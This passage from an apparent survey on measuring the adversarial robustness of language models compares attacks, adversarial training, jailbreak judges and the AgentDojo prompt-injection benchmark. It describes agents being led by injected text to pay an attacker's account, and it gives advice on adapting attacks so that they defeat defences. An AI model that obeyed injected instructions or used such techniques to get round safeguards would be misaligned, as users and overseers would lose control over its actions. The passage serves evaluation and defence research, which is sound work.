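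### Success as a function of computing power

Howe and colleagues also measured how each attack's success rate grew with the computing power it used. They found that a straight line usually fitted the results well when they plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. If $a$ is 1, for example, a doubling takes an attack from 50% to 67%, or from 99% to 99.5%. On this scale the two improvements are equally large, so differences near the ceiling remain visible. They don't become easier to measure, however. With 500 test items, a rise from 99% to 99.5% is a change from five failures to two or three.

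To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute used to pretrain the victim model. For Pythia models, the compute for one attack iteration and the compute for pretraining both grow in proportion to model size, so a given number of iterations uses the same fraction of pretraining compute for every model.

The slope $a$ is a second way to compare models, since a smaller slope means that extra compute helps the attacker less. Under GCG, larger Pythia models generally had smaller slopes on the four natural-language tasks, while size made little difference on the two generated ones. But under BEAST, larger models had steeper slopes on Spam. Under RandomToken, they had smaller slopes on PasswordMatch but steeper ones on WordLength. The generated tasks' labels are correct by construction, which removes one source of error, but the comparison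 between models still depends on the attack.

### Adversarial training on the same tasks

Howe and colleagues defended the model with rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool. They increased GCG from 8 to 64 iterations over the course of training because an attack of fixed strength almost stopped succeeding in later rounds (a floor effect).

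On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, so whether they are easier to defend depends on whether rounds or compute matters more to the defender.

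*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) directly measures the compute needed to defend a model, using a schedule of rounds and attack strengths like that of Howe and colleagues. It counts the compute used until GCG's success rate falls to 10% and is still there at the next check, while clean accuracy stays within 2 points of its starting value. This compute grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. By this estimate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to defend. Since its pretraining takes ten times as much compute, defence takes up about 40% as large a share of the total.

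Both studies also found a clear difference between two versions of the defence. When Howe and colleagues trained small models on RandomToken's examples, GCG's success rate against them fell from over 95% to under 75%. Larger models benefited less. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model trained on RandomToken reached the 10% target.

Moving the added text made the test of the defence harder. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist text added at the end of an email, then used GCG to insert tokens 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted reliably, though this test used only one seed. The smallest Qwen2.5 model withstood the 90% insertion on Spam but not on Harmless, so in this case the harder task revealed a weakness that the easier one did not.

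Howe and colleagues then found how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. For every model size, attack compute grew more slowly than defence compute. For example, if attack compute grew as the square root of defence compute, an attacker would need only 41% more compute when the defender doubled theirs. Defenders started from a better position with larger models, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

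That forecast is based on few successful attacks. A 2% success rate on 500 test items is ten successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%. The two budgets also differ in scope, since the defender's covers training the model once and the attacker's covers attacking a single text.

### The same emails under different attacks

Howe and colleagues' Spam task and the Enron dataset in Advbench, the collection of security tasks, come from the same set of emails published in 2006. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with decision-only access, the success rates on Enron were:

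| Attack on Enron emails | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, both strengths | 0.0% | 182 |
| PWWS | 0.0% | 929 |
| TextFooler | 0.1% | 682 |
| SememePSO | 1.0% | 1,725 |
| BERT-Attack | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| ROCKET | 6.5% | 57 |

These attacks are almost indistinguishable, apart from ROCKET. But on emails from the same source, GCG succeeded about half the time against undefended Pythia models with a millionth of the compute used to pretrain them, and its success rate rose smoothly as the budget grew. The two studies had similar accuracy on unaltered emails, at 99.7% for Chen and colleagues' BERT model and 98% to 99% for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

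Access to the model's internal values is an obvious explanation, but probably not the only one. RandomToken uses only the model's decisions, as Chen and colleagues' attacks did, yet its success also rose smoothly with compute. It could make up to 1,280 attempts per email and add any nonsense, whereas most of the Advbench attacks had to alter existing words.

The comparison can't show how much each of these differences matters, because the victims, the attacks and the preparation of the emails all varied at once. Running RandomToken against Chen and colleagues' BERT model would help. Still, the comparison suggests that a task on which attacks seem indistinguishable may separate them well under another threat model or with a larger budget.

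The version that separates methods better is the less realistic one. Howe and colleagues count errors in both directions, whether the filter lets spam through or blocks legitimate email. One of their examples adds nonsense to a legitimate message about a failed scheduling download, but few spammers would want a filter to block somebody else's email.

### How many right answers are luck?

Howe and colleagues attack only items that the model answered correctly before the attack. On hard tasks such as Helpful, many of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, as they may be on ANLI.

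Suppose that a two-way task has equally many items with each answer, and that the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of them and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{2},$$

and the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{A} = \frac{1-A}{A}.$$

The smallest and largest Pythia models both scored 61% on Helpful. At that accuracy, a model gets 22 answers in 100 right through ability and another 39 by chance, so about 64% of its correct answers are luck. On Harmless, the same calculation gives 68% for the smallest model and 45% for the largest. For the largest model, the share is only 5% on IMDB and 1% on Spam.

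These figures are upper limits because they assume that every error is a failed guess. A model can also be confidently wrong, or it can disagree with a doubtful label, which seems likely on tasks where the labels record people's preferences. If the model with 61% accuracy were confidently wrong on 20% of items, only 31% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

Flipping a guess doesn't show that the model has lost an ability, and it can hide differences between attacks. If two attacks on the model with 61% accuracy both flip every guess, but one flips 40% of the correct answers that aren't guesses and the other flips 60%, their overall success rates are 78% and 86%. The 20-point gap shrinks to about 7 points. A researcher would need about 440 correctly answered items per attack to detect the smaller gap with 80% power, compared with 94 for the larger one.

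Guessing can also make a larger model look more robust than it is. An attack that flips every correct guess and half of the known answers would succeed on 84% of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers on Harmless and 73% of the largest model's. The 11-point difference would come entirely from the larger model guessing less.

(A guess needn't be easy to flip. A model that has learned to ignore everything after the second conversation will keep its guess whatever the attacker adds, so the calculation is most relevant to models without such training.)

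### A rule against describing injuries

A task can instead be easy for people to judge and nearly solved on ordinary inputs, with all of the difficulty coming from the attacker's freedom. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a task like this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued a three-sentence extract from a story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to block any continuation in which someone was newly injured. Injuries included death, illness and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

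The attackers were paid contractors who could write or edit any text, including the extract. An attack succeeded if the classifier passed a sentence that people would say described or implied an injury. In one successful attack, a character is told to look at his hand and asks what is wrong with it. In the continuation, the answer is that it is his only hand.

No program can label free text like this, so two contractors labelled each successful attempt in the final test, and a third broke ties.

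Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on fan fiction extracts and then added three kinds of adversarial example in turn. Contractors wrote the first kind by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to make the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and ranked replacements by how much they lowered the injury score. All four classifiers trained on the same number of examples.

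They then set each classifier to block any continuation it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but raters who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked both about equally.

### Minutes per failure

On 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of which described an injury, three of the classifiers missed two injuries each and the fourth missed three. These results are too close to rank the defences. If the true miss rates matched these results, detecting the difference with 80% power would require about 96,000 injurious snippets per classifier, and people would have to label nearly four million snippets to find that many.

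The time that contractors needed to find a failure separated the classifiers much better. The table gives the average in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three kinds of adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time per failure, and the tool nearly halved it. Researchers can therefore use this measure to compare both defences and attack methods.

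The calculation is simple. If attackers spend a total time $T$ and find $n$ failures, the average time per failure is $T/n$. If failures turn up independently at a constant rate, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To detect that one classifier takes $r$ times as long to break as another, with 80% power, each needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

failures. For a doubling, that is 33 per classifier, or about 21 hours of work in total at the speeds contractors achieved with the tool.

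$T$ includes time spent on unsuccessful attempts, unlike an average over successful attacks alone. It is also informative if the attackers find nothing. Thirty hours without a failure would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the average time is at least ten hours, again assuming a constant rate.

In practice the rate isn't constant, because people discover tricks and reuse them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, without saying which one, and made sure everyone spent at least three days on each. Contractors clocked in and out, and the site clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity.

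### What the minutes leave out

The average depends on what counts as a failure. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. People disagreed about the labels of 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. Because of a mix-up, the people labelling the test examples had no "unsure" option, so some doubtful examples counted as injuries.

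The result also depends on who is attacking. Contractors needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier, but most of the failures they found were indirect. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers got a classifier to pass a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, which is the kind of failure that was best defended against. This single attempt isn't enough to estimate an average, but it shows that a skilled attacker could still find clear failures.

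The doubled time also does not show that the classifier had become better at recognising injuries in general. Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, later suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. That would fit the result on the ordinary test, where adversarial training made no measurable difference. But examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the training had mostly left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

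### Later measures of effort

Since 2025, researchers have used similar measures for current assistants. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute an attack needs to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. Against the 8-billion-parameter base version of Tulu 3, the attacks GCG, PAIR and JailBroken all had a 100% success rate after ten steps. But GCG needed 59.3 trillion operations to reach 50% risk, compared with 11.2 trillion for PAIR and 9.2 trillion for JailBroken.

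*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts attempts instead. Forty people tried to make OpenAI's o1-preview break its content rules while it ran with one of five amounts of computing per answer. The amounts came in random order, and people didn't know which one they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. With only 20 successes per level, the average number of attempts per success would have to differ by a factor of nearly two between levels for the difference to be statistically significant, if successes are rare and independent.

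A harder task can also use a much stricter definition of success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes thousands of hours of human attacks, partly through a public bug bounty, on classifiers that guard an assistant. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), attackers look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight harmful questions in a set. An answer counts only if it scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers self-report how long each strategy took to develop, which is easier to organise than timing them, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but less reliable.

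*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts the rounds of a conversation until a model contradicts itself under pressure. It uses survival analysis, statistical methods from medicine that can include conversations in which the model never failed. Conversations that had drifted furthest from their starting point lasted a median of about four rounds, while those that had drifted least typically lasted to the end of the test, at around eight. An eight-round test can't distinguish a model that would fail in the ninth round from one that would last for fifty, so models that usually reach the end need a longer test.

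## Are open-ended tasks for current assistants and agents a better test?

A program can tell whether an attack on a film-review classifier worked by comparing two labels. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes free text, so a person or another model has to read the answer and judge whether the attack worked. Attackers also usually have no original text to stay close to. They can phrase a request for forbidden instructions in any way, and the model should refuse every version. Researchers therefore seldom need to check whether an edit has changed the correct answer, which was the main difficulty with inference.

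Some assistants also work as *agents*, which can use tools to read email, edit files or transfer money. An attack on an agent can succeed without producing any objectionable text, for example by making the agent pay the wrong account.

### Requests that a model should refuse

HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, is a widely used refusal benchmark. Its test set contains 400 harmful requests on a range of subjects. An attack modifies each request, the model answers, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether the answer is harmful. The ASR is the share of requests whose answers the judge rates as harmful. The StrongREJECT task that Howe and colleagues used works much the same way.

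A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so a refusal test also needs harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in both respects.

### How often is the judge wrong?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the judges on 6,642 answers that people had labelled. The answers came from four open models responding to 100 HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Labellers judged the model's willingness to help, so code that would never run could still count as harmful.

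One automatic judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed with it on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear. The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced sample, where random guessing would score 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Judges are probably more accurate across all answers than on this sample, which left out answers that the first judge had considered safe. Most of those are probably plain refusals that any judge would recognise. If 90% of answers were that easy to judge and a judge got 57% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be almost 96%. But the ASR depends on the answers that a judge flags, and the errors are concentrated there.

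Two measures describe a judge's errors. *Precision* $P$ is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and *recall* $R$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. If the model gives one answer per request, then

$$\text{true ASR} = \text{reported ASR} \times \frac{P}{R}.$$

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a classifier trained to judge jailbreaks had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40% of a set of answers were truly harmful and these figures held, the classifier would give an attack success rate of 47%, the most sensitive chat model about 30%, and the least sensitive about 3%.

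Style can also mislead a judge. When Gao left a harmful answer intact and added harmless framing around it, the chat models judging it changed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. A model that apologises before complying might therefore look more robust than one that simply complies.

Judge error can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 answers per request, and one flagged answer is enough to count as a success. If all 10,000 were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would still flag about ten. The corrected ranking is also uncertain because it ignores recall, which the researchers could not measure because nobody had labelled the unflagged answers.

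Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. This still leaves a high error rate, and the gain may shrink on new answers because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy.

### An agent with a job to do

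Many agent tasks need no judge, because a program can check what the agent did. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In each, a user gives the agent a job, such as paying a bill. A third party has put instructions to do something else, such as sending money to another account, in an email, web page or other text the agent will read. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*.

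The first version had 97 user jobs and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each job with every goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases. After each run, fixed checks test whether the agent finished the user's job and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because injected text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

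They report three scores. *Benign utility* is the share of jobs the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the job without harmful side effects despite the injected text. *Targeted ASR* is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
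| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A different model ranks first on each score. Command R+ had by far the lowest ASR, but it could complete only a quarter of the users' tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks as well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers using AgentDojo can check this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and seeing whether it can carry it out.

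Measuring utility alongside ASR also reveals differences between defences with similar ASRs. Two defences for GPT-4o each reduced the ASR to about 8%. One was a detector that stopped the agent when it found suspicious text, but it raised so many false alarms that utility under attack fell to 21%. The other was a tool filter, which had the agent choose the tools it needed before reading any outside text. Its utility under attack was 56%, slightly higher than with no defence.

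The tool filter's low ASR depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The filter works when the user's job only requires reading and the attacker's goal requires writing or sending. In 17% of cases, the tools for the user's job were also enough for the attack. If all the filter's failures came from those cases, attacks succeeded in about 44% of them (7.5% divided by 17%), which is close to the undefended rate. The same defence would have a much higher ASR on a benchmark with more such cases.

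Debenedetti and colleagues give margins of error of up to 3.9 points, which is what 629 independent cases would produce. But the cases reuse the same 27 goals, and some goals are much easier for an attacker than others. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal never succeeded. If outcomes for the same goal had a correlation of 0.2, the 629 cases would give only as much information as about 115 independent ones, and the margin would be about 9 points. Comparing two models on the same cases reduces this problem, because the mix of easy and hard goals is the same for both.

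The wording of the injected text mattered about as much as the choice of model. Against GPT-4o, the weakest of four standard wordings succeeded in 3.7% of cases and the strongest in 47.7%. An AgentDojo score therefore measures how a model performs under a particular attack, as a TextFooler score does.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, and later versions have over 900 test cases. *StepGuard* (2026) reports both utility and attack success rate on it. The paper also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all of them.

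### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, and some developers now report success over several attempts. The results below come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*; Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat; and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column shows what the result would be if every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others.

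| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
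| Opus 5, Anthropic's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $N$ scenarios. If attempts within a scenario are independent, the expected share of scenarios broken within $k$ attempts is

$$S(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

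The two sides are equal only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The single-attempt rate therefore gives only an upper bound on the success rate of repeated attempts, though an attacker who learns from failed attempts could exceed it.

Anthropic also reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These figures are for models with extended thinking but no additional safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser.

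| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at nearly the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use. But the successful attacks were spread over a third of the coding scenarios, while those in computer use all came from one of the 14 scenarios.

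The ranking also depends on the task, as it did with the older datasets. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 in coding and about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser.

Some of the gaps between models are too small to rank them. Sonnet 5 failed in 7 of 40 coding scenarios and Opus 5 in 13 of 40, but a rough calculation for separate samples shows that this difference could be due to chance. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% power would take about 130 scenarios per model.

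The most realistic condition distinguishes the models least because almost no attacks succeed, a floor effect that is still good news for users. With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards turned on, the attacker succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and in only one against Opus 4.8.

### Can the figures be compared across developers?

Open-ended tasks for current assistants and agents are not a better test in general, as results for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models show. Two developers tested the models and ranked them in opposite orders of robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol,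 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

The tests used different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts, and perhaps different versions of the models. OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. A model may resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists others, as happened when Raina and colleagues trained a classifier on misspellings.

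OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Astra's 0.21% failure rate can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI's figure is an average per attempt and Anthropic's covers up to 15 attempts. The two tests also use different attacks.

Comparisons within one benchmark are better. Anthropic ran its own models and its rivals' on the same test, which it developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Japanese news digest TechFeed. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition. Anthropic cautions that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't directly comparable because that model was one of the competition's targets. The same problem affects ANLI scores for the models its writers tried to fool.

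A single developer's figures can also be hard to compare over time. Anthropic previously reported the browser success rate as a share of the attacks each model encountered, with 100 attempts per environment. Its July test uses environments where the model always sees the attack, with 10 attempts each. Older tests stop being useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and Anthropic's benchmark replaced one that Claude models had nearly saturated.

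### The case against moving to open-ended tasks

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the move to language models has made problems of attack and defence harder to define, solve and evaluate. After a decade of work, researchers still hadn't solved the simple problem of defending against small changes to images.

In open-ended tasks, both the attacker's goal and the limits on the attacker are hard to define. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, whereas a misclassified image is an error by definition. Researchers can compare two image attacks under the same rules by limiting how far the pixels may change. A similar limit on jailbreaks would be arbitrary, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was. Yet without any limit, even asking a model to repeat a harmful text counts as an attack, although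 it reveals nothing important.

A problem without a formal definition is also harder to solve. Researchers can't prove that a defence works if they can't state what it must prevent or which inputs it must withstand. They can't easily search for the worst case either. Automatic search finds very strong attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues point out that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do, so a person might succeed where an automatic attack fails.

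Evaluating open-ended tasks depends on fallible judges. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. Utility is also hard to measure for a system that people use for almost anything. Companies change their models without announcing it, so others may be unable to repeat a test.

These problems make it easy to overestimate a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on static tests, but its own coding test reused an attacker optimised against earlier models on new ones. The coding results for Opus 5 may therefore overstate its robustness to an attacker who targets it directly.

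Rando and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to refusal benchmarks than to agent benchmarks. AgentDojo defines the attacker's goal exactly and checks utility in the same way. Rando and colleagues accept that it measures attack success and utility precisely, but object that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environments are simulated. Attacks are still unrestricted, and many of the best agents are closed systems.

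### The case for them

Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers are finally working on real ones. A sentiment classifier has no tools to misuse and no user whose instructions an outsider could override. Among the simpler tasks, the closest equivalent is PasswordMatch, in which Howe and colleagues told the model to ignore anything after the second password.

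Results from classification can also be misleading. Larger Pythia models were harder to attack when classifying IMDB film reviews. In AgentDojo, however, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. This isn't a fixed rule, since Claude 3 Opus was an exception in 2024 and by 2026 Opus 5 was far more robust than its predecessors. But film reviews could not have revealed the pattern, because a model needs no skill to misclassify one.

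Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state in their papers whether they aim to expose real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding. An ill-defined task can be acceptable for exposing vulnerabilities, since showing that a deployed model can be made to cause harm is useful even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress.

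### Comparisons that still favour simple classification

Classification is better for comparing search methods or forms of training when the comparison needs exact labels. PasswordMatch's labels are correct by construction. AgentDojo's checks are also exact, but someone has to write them by hand for each job and goal. For jailbreaks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* needed thousands of human labels to estimate how often flagged answers were harmful.

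Cost matters when a comparison needs many attempts or training runs. One pass through AgentDojo's 629 cases with GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024. At that price, making 200 attempts per case would cost about $7,000 for one model and one defence, without repeating the runs with different seeds. By contrast, researchers can retrain a small classifier several times and run thousands of queries per text on their own hardware.

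Simple tasks also let researchers test models across a much wider range of sizes. Howe and colleagues could include a classifier with under 8 million parameters because even it did well on IMDB. In AgentDojo, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 completed only about a third of the tasks even when it was not under attack.

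## What must a test task include to support a fair comparison?

A fair comparison of two attacks or two defences needs the same eight things, whether the task is labelling film reviews or running an office agent. Leaving out any one of them can produce a misleading result, and this has already happened with each of the eight.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stated attacker and goal | Nobody can say which errors count | The larger Gemma model's most robust task changed when only unreliable content passed as reliable counted |
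| Labels that someone can check after the attack | An attack can win by changing the right answer | BAE's reviews looked fairly natural, but readers gave only 55% of them the original label |
| High clean accuracy | Attacks get credit for flipping lucky guesses | Up to 64% of the Pythia models' right answers on Helpful may have been luck |
| Several attack strengths | Every method scores near 0% or near 100% | Seven attack settings scored between 0% and 2.2% on SpamAssassin |
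| Equal constraints and budgets | Looser rules or extra tries look like a better method | TextFooler's search lost to the genetic search once both had the same constraints |
| Attacks adapted to each defence | A defence can score well by confusing the search | A lower temperature tripled DeBERTa's score without changing any of its answers |
| The defence's cost on ordinary inputs | Blocking nearly everything looks like security | A detector cut attacks on GPT-4o to 8%, but the agent then finished only 21% of its jobs under attack |
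| Several tasks and training seeds | One dataset or one lucky run decides the ranking | Adversarial label smoothing beat the ordinary kind by 12 points on SST-2 and lost by 4 on Rotten Tomatoes |

Meeting all eight doesn't guarantee a sound result. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a much longer checklist, mainly for image classifiers, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and called it neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected some useless defences to satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

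How high clean accuracy must be depends on the number of labels. With $m$ equally common labels instead of two, the share of lucky guesses among the right answers of a model with accuracy $A$ is at most

$$\frac{1-A}{(m-1)\,A}.$$

Keeping that share below 10% takes an accuracy of about 91% with two labels and 83% with three.

A test task must specify an attacker even when nobody expects a real attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment could refute a claim of robustness or any experiment could. To refute such a claim, researchers must also use attacks that it covers. If a defence is claimed to resist synonym substitution, defeating it with misspellings shows something useful about its practical value but doesn't refute the claim.

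### How to adapt an attack

An *adaptive attack* is an attack designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which defines the term this way, compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack program that ignores the defence produces a fixed kind of input, so a defender can collect samples and train a model to handle them. Gupta and colleagues had this advantage because they trained their detector on TextFooler's output. Real attackers can usually study the defence before they attack, or at least probe it.

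By 2020 nearly every new defence for image classifiers came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests run by their own developers. One common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

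Their own attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. For each defence, they read the paper and the code and formed a hypothesis about why existing attacks failed. They then chose a quantity for the attack to maximise and a method of maximising it, and revised both after each attempt. Several pieces of advice came out of this work:

- Attack the whole defence, including any step that cleans the input first.
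- If the defence has many parts, find the one or two that matter and aim at those.
- Check that the quantity being maximised really tracks success. In several of the original tests, even a perfect search would have failed because it was looking for the wrong thing.
- Try more than one search method. An attack that uses only the model's decisions can work where one that uses its internal values gets stuck.

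Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

### Which rules carry over from images to text?

The rules about what the attacker knows and what testers report stay the same. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out from queries. The random masks in a voting defence such as RanMASK qualify if the program draws new ones each time. Testers should also use attacks that the defence was not trained on, and publish their code and models. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-tested a group of image defences in 2018 spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

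Another rule matters even more for text. When testers run a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, they should count an input as safe only if the model withstands all of them:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}[F(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

This avoids inconclusive results in which one defence does better against one attack and the other against another. For images, Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. In Raina and Gales's experiment on film-review sentences, however, reporting only the strongest of four attacks would have made BERT look about five times as robust as counting all four. (Some of the successes were probably invalid, and the chance of an invalid success also grows with the number of attacks.)

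Limiting the size of a change keeps an image's correct label the same, but even a small change to a text can alter its label. A text task therefore needs either human checks that the label still holds or edits that cannot affect the answer, as in PasswordMatch.

Image researchers also diagnose faulty tests by comparing attacks that read a model's internal values with attacks that see only its outputs. The first kind has more information, so if it does worse, something is probably disrupting it. This inference is weak for text, because an attack must choose whole words or tokens and can't make tiny adjustments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current attacks of the first kind unreliable on language models and generally recommends searching over text directly.

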